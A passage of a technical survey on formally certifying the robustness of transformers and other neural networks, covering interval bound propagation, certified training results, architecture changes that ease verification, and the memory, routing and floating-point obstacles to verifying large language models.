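| 2, 1 | $1+x$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| 1, 0 | $1+x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0, 0 | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |

At $a=3$ and $b=2$, the certified loss has the same gradient with respect to both weights, so gradient descent lowers them at the same rate. Down to the third row, the network computes the same function and only the bound improves. After that, descent keeps shrinking $a$ until the output no longer depends on $x$. If $x$ helps to distinguish the classes, the ordinary loss on other training examples counteracts this shrinking, and the resulting compromise usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

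The same tightening happens in real networks. In *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, IBP alone certified 54.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ on an IBP-trained convolutional network, and a complete verifier raised this only to 56.0%. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions on the perturbation, training converges to a state where the IBP result closely matches the true robustness.

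Early in training the bounds are so wide that the easiest way to reduce the certified loss is to shrink all the weights, as in the last row of the table. Most schedules therefore start with $\varepsilon = 0$ and raise it gradually. The evidence for raising it gradually is a bit less clear than the usual advice suggests. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, by Robin Jia and colleagues, tested it on film-review classifiers. With $\kappa$ rising during training, using the full $\varepsilon$ from the start lowered an LSTM's certified accuracy from 62.5% to 43.7%. With $\kappa$ constant, the LSTM's accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.0%, although a convolutional network still lost nine points.

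### Word substitution before transformers

Jia and colleagues allowed an adversary to replace every word of a review with a synonym, which gives the median review about $10^{31}$ variants. Before enclosing each word's synonyms in a box for IBP, they passed the pretrained word vectors through a small trainable layer, so that training could move synonyms closer together. Without this layer, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy. With it, the results on 1,000 test reviews were:

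| Model and training | Correct under attack | Certified by IBP |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional, random synonyms added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional, certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM, certified | 64.7% | 63.0% |

Certified training lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% even on its training data, and making it deeper or wider didn't help.

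Jia and colleagues also trained a model with attention to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They certified it on 72.4% of test examples, almost the same as a model that sums the word vectors (72.7%). But this form of attention was easy to verify, because the words of one sentence attended only to the words of the other, and the adversary could change only one of the two sentences. Each attention score therefore multiplied a varying vector by a constant one.

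*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) limits the adversary to a few substitutions, at most $\delta$. A box can't express this limit because it lets every word change at once, so the paper uses a simplex. Its corners are the original sentence and every version with one substitution, with each version moved $\delta$ times as far from the original. For $\delta = 2$, a sentence with two substitutions lies halfway between two of these corners. The first layer of a convolutional network is affine, so evaluating it at the corners gives its exact output ranges over the simplex.

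Their results are a good argument for training on an upper bound. On SST with up to three typos per sentence, an adversarially trained network was correct on 74.9% of sentences under the attack used in training, but only 25.8% when every combination of typos was tried. The IBP-trained network scored 73.1% in both tests, though its clean accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% for normal training. With synonyms, there were far fewer variants to try, and IBP training was only about two points better than adversarial training (76.5% against 74.6%). All the networks were shallow and convolutional.

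### A transformer and an LSTM side by side

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) extended certified training to a transformer in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, the paper behind the auto_LiRPA library. The transformer had one layer, four heads and a hidden size of 64, read at most 32 tokens, and used layer normalisation without dividing by the standard deviation. They compared it on SST-2 with a one-layer bidirectional LSTM of the same hidden size, allowing up to six synonym substitutions per sentence.

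The simplex doesn't help here. A transformer's first layer processes each position separately, so the moved corners only make each word's box wider, and all the words can still change together. Xu and colleagues therefore combined IBP for the intermediate ranges with one backward pass of linear bounds, which can take the limit on substitutions into account. The verifier finds the worst synonym at each position, as it would without a limit, but subtracts only the $\delta$ largest reductions from the bound. (Xu and colleagues use dynamic programming, which gives the same result.)

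Instead of raising $\varepsilon$ for a ball, they moved each synonym's vector gradually from the original word to its true place over the first ten epochs. In the standard schedule, the linear bounds also gave way to pure IBP during this phase. An alternative schedule kept the linear bounds throughout and trained for a single substitution. The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy for one and six substitutions, in per cent:

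| Training | LSTM: clean / one / six | Transformer: clean / one / six |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.9 / 0 / 0 | 82.0 / 65.0 / 38.7 |
| IBP only | 79.8 / 76.2 / 76.2 | 78.4 / 76.6 / 76.6 |
| Linear bounds, then IBP | 79.4 / 76.6 / 76.6 | 78.5 / 77.4 / 77.4 |
| Linear bounds throughout | 81.7 / 77.3 / 72.0 | 79.2 / 77.0 / 73.9 |

The normally trained networks were verified with linear bounds because IBP certified only 0.6% of sentences on either one. Without certified training, linear bounds are useful on the transformer but fail completely on the LSTM. After certified training, the two architectures are about equal, and the transformer's certified accuracy is within 1.1 points of its clean accuracy.

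In the second and third rows, the certified accuracy hardly depends on how many words may change. IBP can't represent a limit on the number of substitutions, so these networks learned to withstand changes to all the words at once.

### Loss fusion

Linear bounds take a lot of computation when there are many classes, because each margin needs its own set of coefficients in the backward pass. With 200 classes, this takes roughly 200 times as much computation as bounding a single margin. Xu and colleagues introduced loss fusion, which treats the loss as the last neuron of the network. The verifier bounds the sum $1+\sum_i e^{-m_i}$ directly and then takes the logarithm, so it needs only one set of coefficients for any number of classes.

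It can also give a tighter bound. Suppose two rival classes have margins $t$ and $-t$, where $t$ lies in $[-1,1]$. Bounding each margin separately allows both to be $-1$, so the bound on the sum $1 + e^{-t} + e^{t}$ is $1 + 2e \approx 6.44$. If we replace each exponential by its chord, the terms in $t$ cancel and the bound is $1 + e + e^{-1} \approx 4.09$, the true maximum. In practice the bound isn't always tighter, because the chords rely on IBP ranges for the margins, which can be wider than the ranges from linear bounds.

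Xu and colleagues measured the savings on convolutional networks:

| Network and data | Normal training | Without fusion | With fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 (10 classes), time per epoch | 14.8 s | 132.7 s | 55.8 s |
| The same, GPU memory | 4.7 GB | 43.7 GB | 18.6 GB |
| ResNeXt, TinyImageNet (200 classes), time per epoch | 21.5 s | 5,581 s | 119 s |

The last row uses the largest batch that fits into memory in each case. Loss fusion therefore made certified training with linear bounds practical for 200 classes. It does little for the sentiment transformer, which has only two classes and one margin. It would help much more with a model that predicts the next word, where every word in the vocabulary is a class.

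### What makes attention hard to train this way

Take a query and two keys with 64 coordinates each, all centred on 1. IBP adds up the variation of all 64 products in a score, and the softmax then turns the scores into weights. If we vary the half-width of the coordinates, the lowest weight that IBP allows for the first key changes as follows:

| Half-width of each coordinate | Range of each score around its centre | Lowest weight |
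|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±8 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.25 | ±4 | 0.0003 |
| 0.05 | ±0.8 | 0.17 |

The clean attention weight is 0.5. Halving the half-widths from 0.5 to 0.25 is progress, but the loss barely changes because the bound on the attention weight stays practically at zero. The softmax is saturated and passes back almost no gradient. This is another reason to start with a tiny $\varepsilon$, where the bounds still respond to changes in the model's parameters.

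The easiest way to narrow the scores is to shrink the query and key matrices. All scores then approach zero, and the head gives every word nearly the same weight. A head can also become easier to certify by concentrating on one word. Suppose one key's score is 1 higher than the other's on the clean input, and the perturbation lets this lead vary between 0.5 and 1.5. The first key's weight then lies between 0.62 and 0.82. Multiplying all the scores by 0.1 narrows this range to between 0.51 and 0.54, and multiplying them by 8 narrows it to between 0.98 and 1.00. The narrowing from larger scores agrees with Ataei's result that the gap nearly vanishes when one key is certain to dominate.

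If the lead can vary between −1 and 3, however, larger scores make the range of the weight much wider, and only shrinking the scores narrows it. IBP produces wide ranges like this early in training, so it will probably favour flat attention unless $\varepsilon$ rises slowly enough for a clear lead to develop first.

Whether this happens in trained models is an open question. Xu and colleagues report accuracies but not attention weights. One of the models tested by Jia and colleagues did no better than a sum of word vectors. Flat attention could explain that result, but so could many other things. A direct test would be to replace the trained attention weights with a plain average and see whether certified accuracy falls.

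One experiment with an LSTM gives some reason for optimism. Jia and colleagues trained the model to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an adversary could replace all the words in between. It reached 100% certified accuracy, so certified training can preserve a dependence on specific distant words. The model first needed 50 epochs of ordinary training, without which it got stuck in a poor solution.

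### Deeper models and images

Depth remains the main obstacle. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied IBP to BERT and got no usable result, because the intervals grew exponentially from layer to layer. Ramping up $\varepsilon$ only postpones this problem, since the intervals must still be narrow at the final $\varepsilon$.

For vision transformers, much of the work on robust training does not use propagated bounds. Wei and colleagues, for example, trained their MNIST attention networks against attacks. *CertViT* (2023) starts from a pretrained network and reduces the bound on its Lipschitz constant. Before this reduction, the bound for a normally trained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 was $8.2\times10^{16}$, compared with $2.7\times10^4$ for a small convolutional network, and neither network had any certified accuracy.

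*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) obtains its guarantees by adding noise to the input. Combining the noise with adversarial training raised certified accuracy on three image datasets. On one of them, using both from the start made the network ignore the image and output only the class frequencies. Training with noise first and adding adversarial training later solved this. IBP training fails in a similar way when the perturbation is large from the start.

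There is little published evidence on training attention models with propagated bounds. The main examples are the one-layer transformer of Xu and colleagues and the one-layer models trained with ARC-Tran. Research on certified training still concentrates on ReLU networks for images, and its most useful finding for transformers may be that tighter bounds don't make better training losses. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) summarises earlier evidence that training with linear bounds consistently gives worse results than training with IBP. A common explanation is that tighter bounds change abruptly as the weights change, which makes the loss harder to minimise.

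The best recent methods combine IBP with attacks. SABR, for example, uses an attack to find a damaging input and propagates only a small box around it. The training loss is then no longer a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still sound because a separate verifier produces them after training.

### Reading the trade between clean and certified accuracy

Every method of this kind has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as $\kappa$ or the $\varepsilon$ used in training. A single pair of numbers shows only one of the possible compromises. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare methods by their Pareto fronts instead. The front contains the settings for which no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They ran 300 training trials per method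 and dataset to find these settings automatically. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the results for three methods were:

| Method | *CTBENCH*: clean / certified | After the new search: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 69.2% / 56.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (IBP with a backward pass) | 67.6% / 57.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 80.2% / 64.4% |

In *CTBENCH*, SABR leads CROWN-IBP by 10.3 points of clean accuracy and 6.5 points of certified accuracy. After the hyperparameter search, its lead shrinks to 3.8 and 3.5 points. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from comparing against poorly tuned older methods. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, all the methods perform about equally.

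Even these figures are somewhat too high, because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned their settings on the test set. Researchers in this field often do this, and they did the same so that their results could be compared with earlier work. When they tuned on separate data instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

In the transformer results of Xu and colleagues, replacing normal training with training that uses linear bounds throughout lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points and raises certified accuracy against one word substitution by 12 points. Switching to the schedule that ends with IBP lowers clean accuracy by another 0.7 points. It raises certified accuracy by only 0.4 points for one substitution, but by 3.5 points for six. Which network is better therefore depends on how many words an attacker can realistically change.

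The comparison between architectures is less certain. Xu and colleagues trained the LSTM with pure IBP for one substitution and for six. IBP doesn't account for the number of substitutions, so the training procedure was the same in both cases. Yet the single run for one substitution reached 81.3% clean and 78.2% certified accuracy, while the five runs for six substitutions averaged 79.8% and 76.2%. A two-point difference between an LSTM and a transformer could therefore come from the random seed alone.

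## Which changes of architecture make transformers easier to verify?

Certified training changes only a network's weights, but designers can also replace the operations that verifiers bound badly. The most direct evidence that this works comes from Shi and colleagues, who ran the same verifier on transformers with and without a change to layer normalisation. Most changes to attention are justified instead by a mathematical limit on how much the network can amplify a perturbation, and few experiments test whether these changes improve propagated bounds.

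### Layer normalisation

Dividing by a standard deviation that might be close to zero makes the bounds very wide, and linear bounds easily allow a standard deviation that small. The verifier has to bound the square of each coordinate's difference from the mean, and the lower bound can't be negative because a square root comes next. If the difference can be either positive or negative, the only valid linear lower bound that is never negative is the constant zero. When this happens for many coordinates, the lower bound on the standard deviation is tiny.

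The simplified version subtracts the mean and applies the learned gain and bias. All of this is affine, so the verifier loses nothing. Shi and colleagues compared it with standard normalisation and with no normalisation at all. Each cell gives the clean accuracy, the average certified $\ell_2$ radius for one altered word, and that radius as a share of the distance to the closest word that flips the label:

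| Dataset, layers | Standard | Mean subtracted only | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 91.7% / 0.019 / 0.13% | 91.5% / 0.483 / 48% | 91.4% / 0.447 / 49% |
| Yelp, 2 | 92.0% / 0.002 / 0.02% | 91.5% / 0.149 / 14% | 91.5% / 0.154 / 15% |
| SST, 1 | 83.0% / 0.013 / 0.08% | 83.2% / 0.454 / 69% | 83.0% / 0.447 / 71% |
| SST, 2 | 82.5% / 0.003 / 0.02% | 83.5% / 0.315 / 50% | 83.5% / 0.306 / 50% |

Removing the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point on Yelp and not at all on SST. Subtracting the mean makes little difference to accuracy, since the models without any normalisation do about as well.

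The raw radii are hard to compare, because the distance to the nearest word that flips the label is about 15 in the standard models and about 1 or less in the others. The standard models also normalise the word vectors right after the embedding table. This removes most of the effect of a vector's length, so little in training keeps the vectors short. On the one-layer Yelp model, the simplified version's radius is 25 times larger than the standard version's, but several hundred times larger when each is divided by its model's distance to the nearest label-flipping word.

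The order of normalisation and attention matters too. The polynomial zonotopes in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* keep first-layer query-key products exact in a small BERT, which normalises after attention. GPT-2 normalises before attention, so each attention score involves two perturbed standard deviations, and the method has to add an independent error term, which keeps the bound valid but loosens it. From the second layer on, normalising after attention no longer helps, because every query and key comes after some normalisation. With the simplified normalisation, which only subtracts the mean, the order would not matter even in the first layer, because that operation is affine.

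### Sparsemax and exact answers

The softmax is curved everywhere. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, replace it with sparsemax, which computes the weights as

$$a_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\, 0),$$

with $\tau$ set so that the weights sum to one. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, $\tau$ is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The softmax would give 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

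With sparsemax, the attention weights are affine functions of the scores for any fixed set of keys with positive weights. A solver can therefore represent sparsemax exactly, using binary variables to record the order of the scores and which weights are positive. The transformer still multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, so finding the closest input that changes the label is a mixed-integer quadratic problem. Liao and colleagues gave this problem to the commercial solver Gurobi. They also used the simplified layer normalisation.

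Their network has one layer, two heads with four coordinates each, and about 1,600 neurons in total. It receives one second of driving data, as ten time steps with 14 features each, and predicts whether and when a car will leave its lane. Only the last time step could vary, but the problem still had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints.

The solver took an average of 2,367 seconds on five test inputs, including the hardest ones, where it was stopped after an hour. Two additions cut the average to 223 seconds. The first computes a range for each attention weight in advance, using the same rule as for the softmax. The second searches the ball in thin shells from the centre outwards, because inputs that change the label often lie close to the original.

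Sparsemax did not reduce accuracy on this task. The one-layer network predicted the direction of departure correctly in 98.3% of cases, compared with 98.0% for a transformer with softmax and standard normalisation. With two layers, both were correct in about 98.5% of cases.

Exact radii allow a fair comparison of architectures, because a smaller radius can't result from a loose bound. Liao and colleagues compared the transformer with a multilayer perceptron of similar size that replaces attention with another feed-forward block. On 60 inputs, the transformer had the larger radius 26 times and the smaller one 32 times, which is close to even. They then trained five networks of each kind and tested 20 inputs on each. At a radius of 0.01, the perceptrons were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in 69. This is clearer evidence that the transformers are less robust, although it comes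 from only ten networks and one task.

Sparsemax may be partly responsible. With two keys, its weight changes by half the change in the score difference, while the softmax weight changes by at most a quarter of it. If the difference ranges over $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the sparsemax weight lies in $[0.25, 0.75]$ and the softmax weight in $[0.38, 0.62]$. Training could compensate by making the scores smaller. Liao and colleagues did not verify softmax transformers, so their results can't separate the effect of sparsemax from that of attention in general.

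### Attention with a finite Lipschitz constant

Lipschitz certificates need a constant that limits how fast the output can change at any input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product attention has no such constant. This is true even when each token is a single number and the score is the product of two tokens. Suppose the tokens are $0$, $R$ and $-R$. The first token gives all three the same weight, so its output is 0. With $R = 100$, moving this token to 0.01 changes its scores for the other two to 1 and −1, which raises its output to about 57. When the first token is 0, the rate of change of its output with respect to its value is $(2R^2+1)/3$, which grows without limit as $R$ increases.

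The Lipschitz constant is finite inside any ball, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) lists several formulas for it. Bound propagation works inside a ball, so the theorem does not rule it out.

Kim and colleagues propose a score based on distance instead:

$$s_{ij} = -\frac{\|q_i - k_j\|_2^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

In the example, the two distant tokens now get almost no weight, so the output barely changes. The queries and keys must also share one weight matrix, so that each token is at distance zero from itself. This prevents very distant tokens from dominating the average.

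The resulting constant is finite but grows with sequence length. For heads with 64 coordinates, the length-dependent factor in the $\ell_2$ bound is about 6 for 32 tokens and 75 for 1,024. The bound multiplies this factor by the norms of the weight matrices, and the bound for successive layers is the product of their individual bounds.

On character-level language modelling with a fixed learning rate, distance-based attention reached a best test loss of 1.008 with 12 layers, compared with 1.017 for dot-product attention with 8, but it was clearly worse with two layers (1.168 against 1.061). Dividing each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound raised the loss further, and that model needed 16 layers to reach 1.029, about what dot-product attention achieved with four. Kim and colleagues used this version to build invertible networks, not to certify robustness.

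Distance-based attention scores might also help bound propagation. If queries and keys share a matrix $W$, the difference $q_i - k_j$ equals $W^\top(x_i - x_j)$, which is affine in the token embeddings. Each term of the score is then the square of one number instead of a product of two, and any perturbation common to both tokens cancels before the squaring. The main experiments with CROWN-BaF and DeepT used dot products, so they don't measure this benefit.

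Other Lipschitz designs could make verification harder. LipsFormer, a vision transformer described in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), scales down its residual branches and replaces layer normalisation with a version that only centres the vectors, much like the simplification by Shi and colleagues. But it also replaces the dot product with a cosine, which divides by the lengths of the query and the key, so a verifier would again have to divide by perturbed quantities.

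### Certificates from Lipschitz constants

*CertViT* converts pretrained vision transformers from dot-product to distance-based attention before lowering their Lipschitz bounds. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) mentions the more drastic option of using attention weights that don't depend on the input. This makes the weighted average affine, but which tokens the network attends to can no longer vary with the input.

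*LipNeXt* (2026), the Lipschitz method that has scaled furthest, replaces attention with feature shifts, which mix information between positions without changing distances. It reports certified vision models with up to billions of parameters and better ImageNet results than earlier Lipschitz methods. *LipShiFT* (2025) also builds a vision transformer around shifts, and CertViT is the only other transformer in its comparison of certified models. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

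These certificates also require a valid upper bound on each matrix norm. Brau and colleagues point out that the commonly used power method approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large.

### Penalising sensitivity

A regulariser keeps the architecture and adds a penalty to the training loss. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, penalise the sensitivity of attention. They use interval arithmetic to bound how fast each output coordinate can change with each input coordinate, then add up these bounds over all the attention layers. They tested the trained models mainly with attacks.

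Their results for small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 include several Lipschitz designs. LNFormer rescales the attention scores, and SpecFormer penalises the largest singular values of the weight matrices. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under one-step attack | Under iterative attack | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.1% | 45.6% | 22.4% | 1 |
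| Distance-based attention | 79.7% | 40.0% | 13.4% | 2.5 |
| LNFormer | 75.8% | 33.7% | 7.8% | 4.5 |
| LipsFormer | 71.1% | 31.5% | 4.2% | 5.5 |
| SpecFormer | 88.5% | 50.6% | 29.5% | 1.5 |
| ART | 85.1% | 51.2% | 48.3% | 1.25 |

The three models with redesigned attention are less accurate and less robust than the standard transformer. A finite Lipschitz constant can still be large, and Brau and colleagues stress that such networks need a loss that rewards large margins. The comparison may also be unfair to these designs, since it comes from the developers of a competing method.

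On film reviews, ART raised BERT's accuracy under a word-substitution attack from 10.3% to 85.3%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The clean accuracy of 91.9% in the main results is hard to reconcile with the figure of more than 99% in a study of the penalty's strength on the same dataset. The penalty also lengthened an epoch by only 1%, which is surprisingly little given that a single BERT head with 128 tokens has about 800 million pairs of input and output coordinates. The code presumably uses an approximation that needs less computation.

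Bouri and colleagues also report certified radii, including one of at least 0.5 for 96.9% of the reviews, but these certificates are not valid. Their formula keeps the change in the predicted class's score below the margin but ignores changes in the other scores. If the margin is 1, the label flips when the predicted class's score falls by 0.6 and a rival's rises by 0.6. They also approximate the sensitivity instead of bounding it. A better test would be to train small transformers with and without the penalty and run the same sound verifier on both.

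### Use outside verification research

Widely used language models have not adopted these changes for the sake of verification. The Llama models, for example, use RMSNorm, which drops the subtraction of the mean but keeps the division by the vector's size, the step that makes verification harder. Some recent models, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, normalise their queries and keys, which resembles cosine attention, but the purpose is to stabilise training. Brau and colleagues likewise consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

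The evidence that these changes help verification also comes from small models. Liao and colleagues verified a single layer, and Shi and colleagues compared normalisations in models with at most two layers. Later studies used the simplified normalisation in deeper networks but did not compare it with the standard version. The benefit may well grow with depth, since on Yelp the simplified version's certified radius was 25 times the standard version's with one layer and about 75 times with two.

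## How far are these methods from frontier-scale language models?

The GaLileo experiments produced certified radii for 12-layer sentiment classifiers, which are as deep as GPT-2 small. Other differences are much larger. Phi-3.5-MoE, an open-weight language model from 2024, offers a more recent comparison. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists it with 32 layers and 42 billion parameters, and Microsoft's published configuration gives the other figures.

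| | Verified classifiers | GPT-2 small | Phi-3.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| Width | 128 to 512 | 768 | 4,096 |
| Input | a sentence or short review | up to 1,024 tokens | up to 131,072 tokens |
| Positions that can vary | 1 | any | any |
| Possible outputs | 2 classes | 50,257 tokens | about 32,000 tokens |

The classifiers also used the simplified layer normalisation, and their radii were tiny. *STR-Cert* let every position vary in its text-reading models, but these had at most six layers and 80 image patches. Phi-3.5-MoE is itself much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, another open-weight model, which has 671 billion parameters.

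### The memory bill

Suppose a verifier stores linear bounds on one layer's output in GPT-2 small, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The output has $1{,}024 \times 768 = 786{,}432$ numbers. If every token can vary, the input has equally many coordinates, and each output number needs a coefficient for each of them. One matrix of bounds therefore has

$$786{,}432^2 \approx 6.2 \times 10^{11}$$

entries, which take about 2.5 terabytes at four bytes each. If only one token can vary, the matrix has 768 columns and takes 2.4 gigabytes. But each layer also has 12 heads with $1{,}024^2$ scores each, or 12.6 million in total, and linear bounds on these take 39 gigabytes even for a single perturbed token. The same sums for Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 32 heads per layer, give:

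| One matrix of bounds on | GPT-2 small, 1,024 tokens | Phi-3.5-MoE, 1,024 tokens | Phi-3.5-MoE, 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer output, all tokens vary | 2.5 TB | 70 TB | 1.2 million TB |
| Layer output, one token varies | 2.4 GB | 69 GB | 8.8 TB |
| Attention scores, one token varies | 39 GB | 550 GB | 9,000 TB |

DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168, so the first entry at 1,024 tokens would be about 215 terabytes. Every figure doubles because the verifier needs separate matrices for the lower and upper bounds. The causal mask removes about half of the attention scores.

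A verifier can save memory by bounding the scores in batches, keeping only the numerical ranges and discarding the coefficients. But this is slow, because each score needs a backward pass that takes about as much computation as a gradient. At 100 gradients per second, the lower bounds on one layer's 6.3 million unmasked scores would take about 17 hours for a single prompt.

Zonotopes need less memory if the verifier merges noise terms as DeepT does. With 10,000 terms, one layer's output in GPT-2 small takes 31 gigabytes. But each of the 6.3 million attention scores adds at least one new term, so the verifier would have to merge almost all of these terms and lose the cancellations that make zonotopes tight. Richer shapes need even more memory. Winninger and colleagues report that a hybrid constrained zonotope with 1,000 variables and 1,000 noise terms takes about 10 gigabytes, or 300 megabytes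 if the program stores only the nonzero entries. One layer's output in GPT-2 small has almost 800 times as many variables.

Adding GPUs eases the memory limit somewhat. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, ran auto_LiRPA on two GPUs. Storing half of the weights on each cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide feed-forward networks and left the bounds unchanged. Splitting the coefficient matrices as well halved peak memory, but the program then used IBP for some intermediate ranges, and the output bounds of a six-layer network changed by up to 792.

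Splitting the weights saves almost no memory in branch and bound, because the tuned slopes take up most of the space. A two-layer vision transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights needed about 1 gigabyte per GPU for 78 subproblems. With one lower and one upper slope for every product in attention, GPT-2 small at 1,024 tokens would need 1.6 billion slopes per layer, 13 times the number of parameters in the whole model.

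### Looseness and expert routing

Bounds would loosen with depth even with unlimited memory. If DeepT's average radius on Yelp kept shrinking at the rate measured between six and twelve layers, it would be about 0.0004 at 32 layers. This estimate is for narrow models with simplified normalisation and only one altered word.

Many large models also use mixture-of-experts layers, which none of the verifiers described so far was built to handle. Each layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, for example, has 16 feed-forward networks, called experts. A small router scores them for each token and uses only the best two. The output can therefore jump when two router scores cross. Suppose one expert outputs 1, another outputs −1, and the router picks whichever has the higher score. If the scores can cross anywhere in the perturbation ball, a sound bound must run from −1 to 1 however small the ball is, whereas the slack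 in a product shrinks with the square of the radius. The network does produce both values, but the verifier has to carry the whole range between them through every later layer. Checking each route separately isn't feasible, because 120 pairs of experts in each of 32 layers give one token about $10^{66}$ possible routes.

Wang and colleagues found that perturbing the input changed the selected experts for more than half of the tokens in two other mixture-of-experts models. Their method, CertMoE, uses randomised smoothing, which masks random words, instead of bound propagation. It first certifies that the most-used experts stay within a larger pool, then certifies the vote of a network restricted to that pool. On SST-2, attacks broke 0 to 12% of CertMoE's certificates, compared with 33 to 39% of those from two earlier smoothing methods. However, CertMoE certified only 22 to 64% of the inputs,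 while the earlier methods certified 86 to 96%.

The masking rate is a more likely cause of the broken certificates than routing, which Wang and colleagues blame, because smoothing works with any network, including one with experts. The experiments masked 20% of the words, so an altered word stays visible in about 80% of the copies. In the worst case it flips the vote in all of those copies, and no majority would survive that. Certificates at this rate therefore rest on an estimate of how much the altered word matters rather than on a guaranteed limit. CertMoE uses such estimates too, and it builds its pool of experts from counts over the whole sentence, so a single token may still use an expert outside the pool.

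### Generating text one token at a time

A language model appends each token it produces to its input, so a verifier has to certify an answer one token at a time. For each token, it must prove that the model's most likely choice is the same for every input in a ball. An answer of 100 tokens needs 100 such proofs, each on a sequence one token longer than the last. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.99, all 100 would succeed 37% of the time.

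If the verifier can't prove which token comes next, it has to follow every continuation that it can't rule out. Two options at each of 20 steps give about a million continuations. Many systems also pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so even a fixed prompt has many possible answers, and a guarantee has to be about probabilities instead of a single output.

*BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that computes sound bounds on a model's output distribution. It explores possible outputs until it has resolved every sequence whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance, and the paper proves that no other method can do this with fewer runs of the model. At a tolerance of 0.001, at most 1,000 complete answers can exceed the tolerance. Long answers are harder to verify because they require a much smaller tolerance. If the model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole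 answer has a probability of about 0.00003.

A bound for one prompt doesn't carry over to others, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that practical verification needs sets of inputs that can be described compactly, such as all texts that match a formal grammar, because a verifier that only runs the model would have to try every text.

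### Proofs about real numbers and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but language models usually run in 16-bit or smaller formats. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, $256 + 1$ gives 256. Rounding also makes results depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ is 0, but $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$ is 1, and a GPU may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a particular computing environment. Every verifier tested in the paper gave wrong results on these networks.

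Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic, using three ordinary feed-forward image classifiers. In 32-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared only at radii below about 0.000002, and a search at the usual, much larger radii found none for real test images. In 16-bit arithmetic, they appeared at radii from 0.0004 to 0.009, a range that includes CROWN-BaF's average radius of 0.0037 for 12-layer SST classifiers. Rounding may therefore not be negligible at such small radii, but the networks and the scales of their inputs differ, so this doesn't show that CROWN-BaF's certificates are false.

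Anyone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every neuron in a network's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect again at the output. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause rounding errors that exceed the small differences between classes. The MNIST classifier was still 98.3% accurate, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false.

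Murray bounds the rounding error over the whole ball and requires a correspondingly larger margin. The method covers feed-forward networks with activations such as ReLU, which a computer evaluates without rounding. It excludes smooth functions such as the sigmoid, so it doesn't yet apply to softmax attention.

### No formula for a harmless answer

For a classifier, the property to prove is that a margin stays positive, but nobody has a comparable formula for a harmless answer. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) notes that people disagree about whether an output shows a harmful skill, and that no algorithm can decide the question in general. A second network could provide a formal property by scoring answers for harmfulness. However, a proof would guarantee only a low score, which harmful answers could also receive if the second network failed to recognise them.

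### Certified edits

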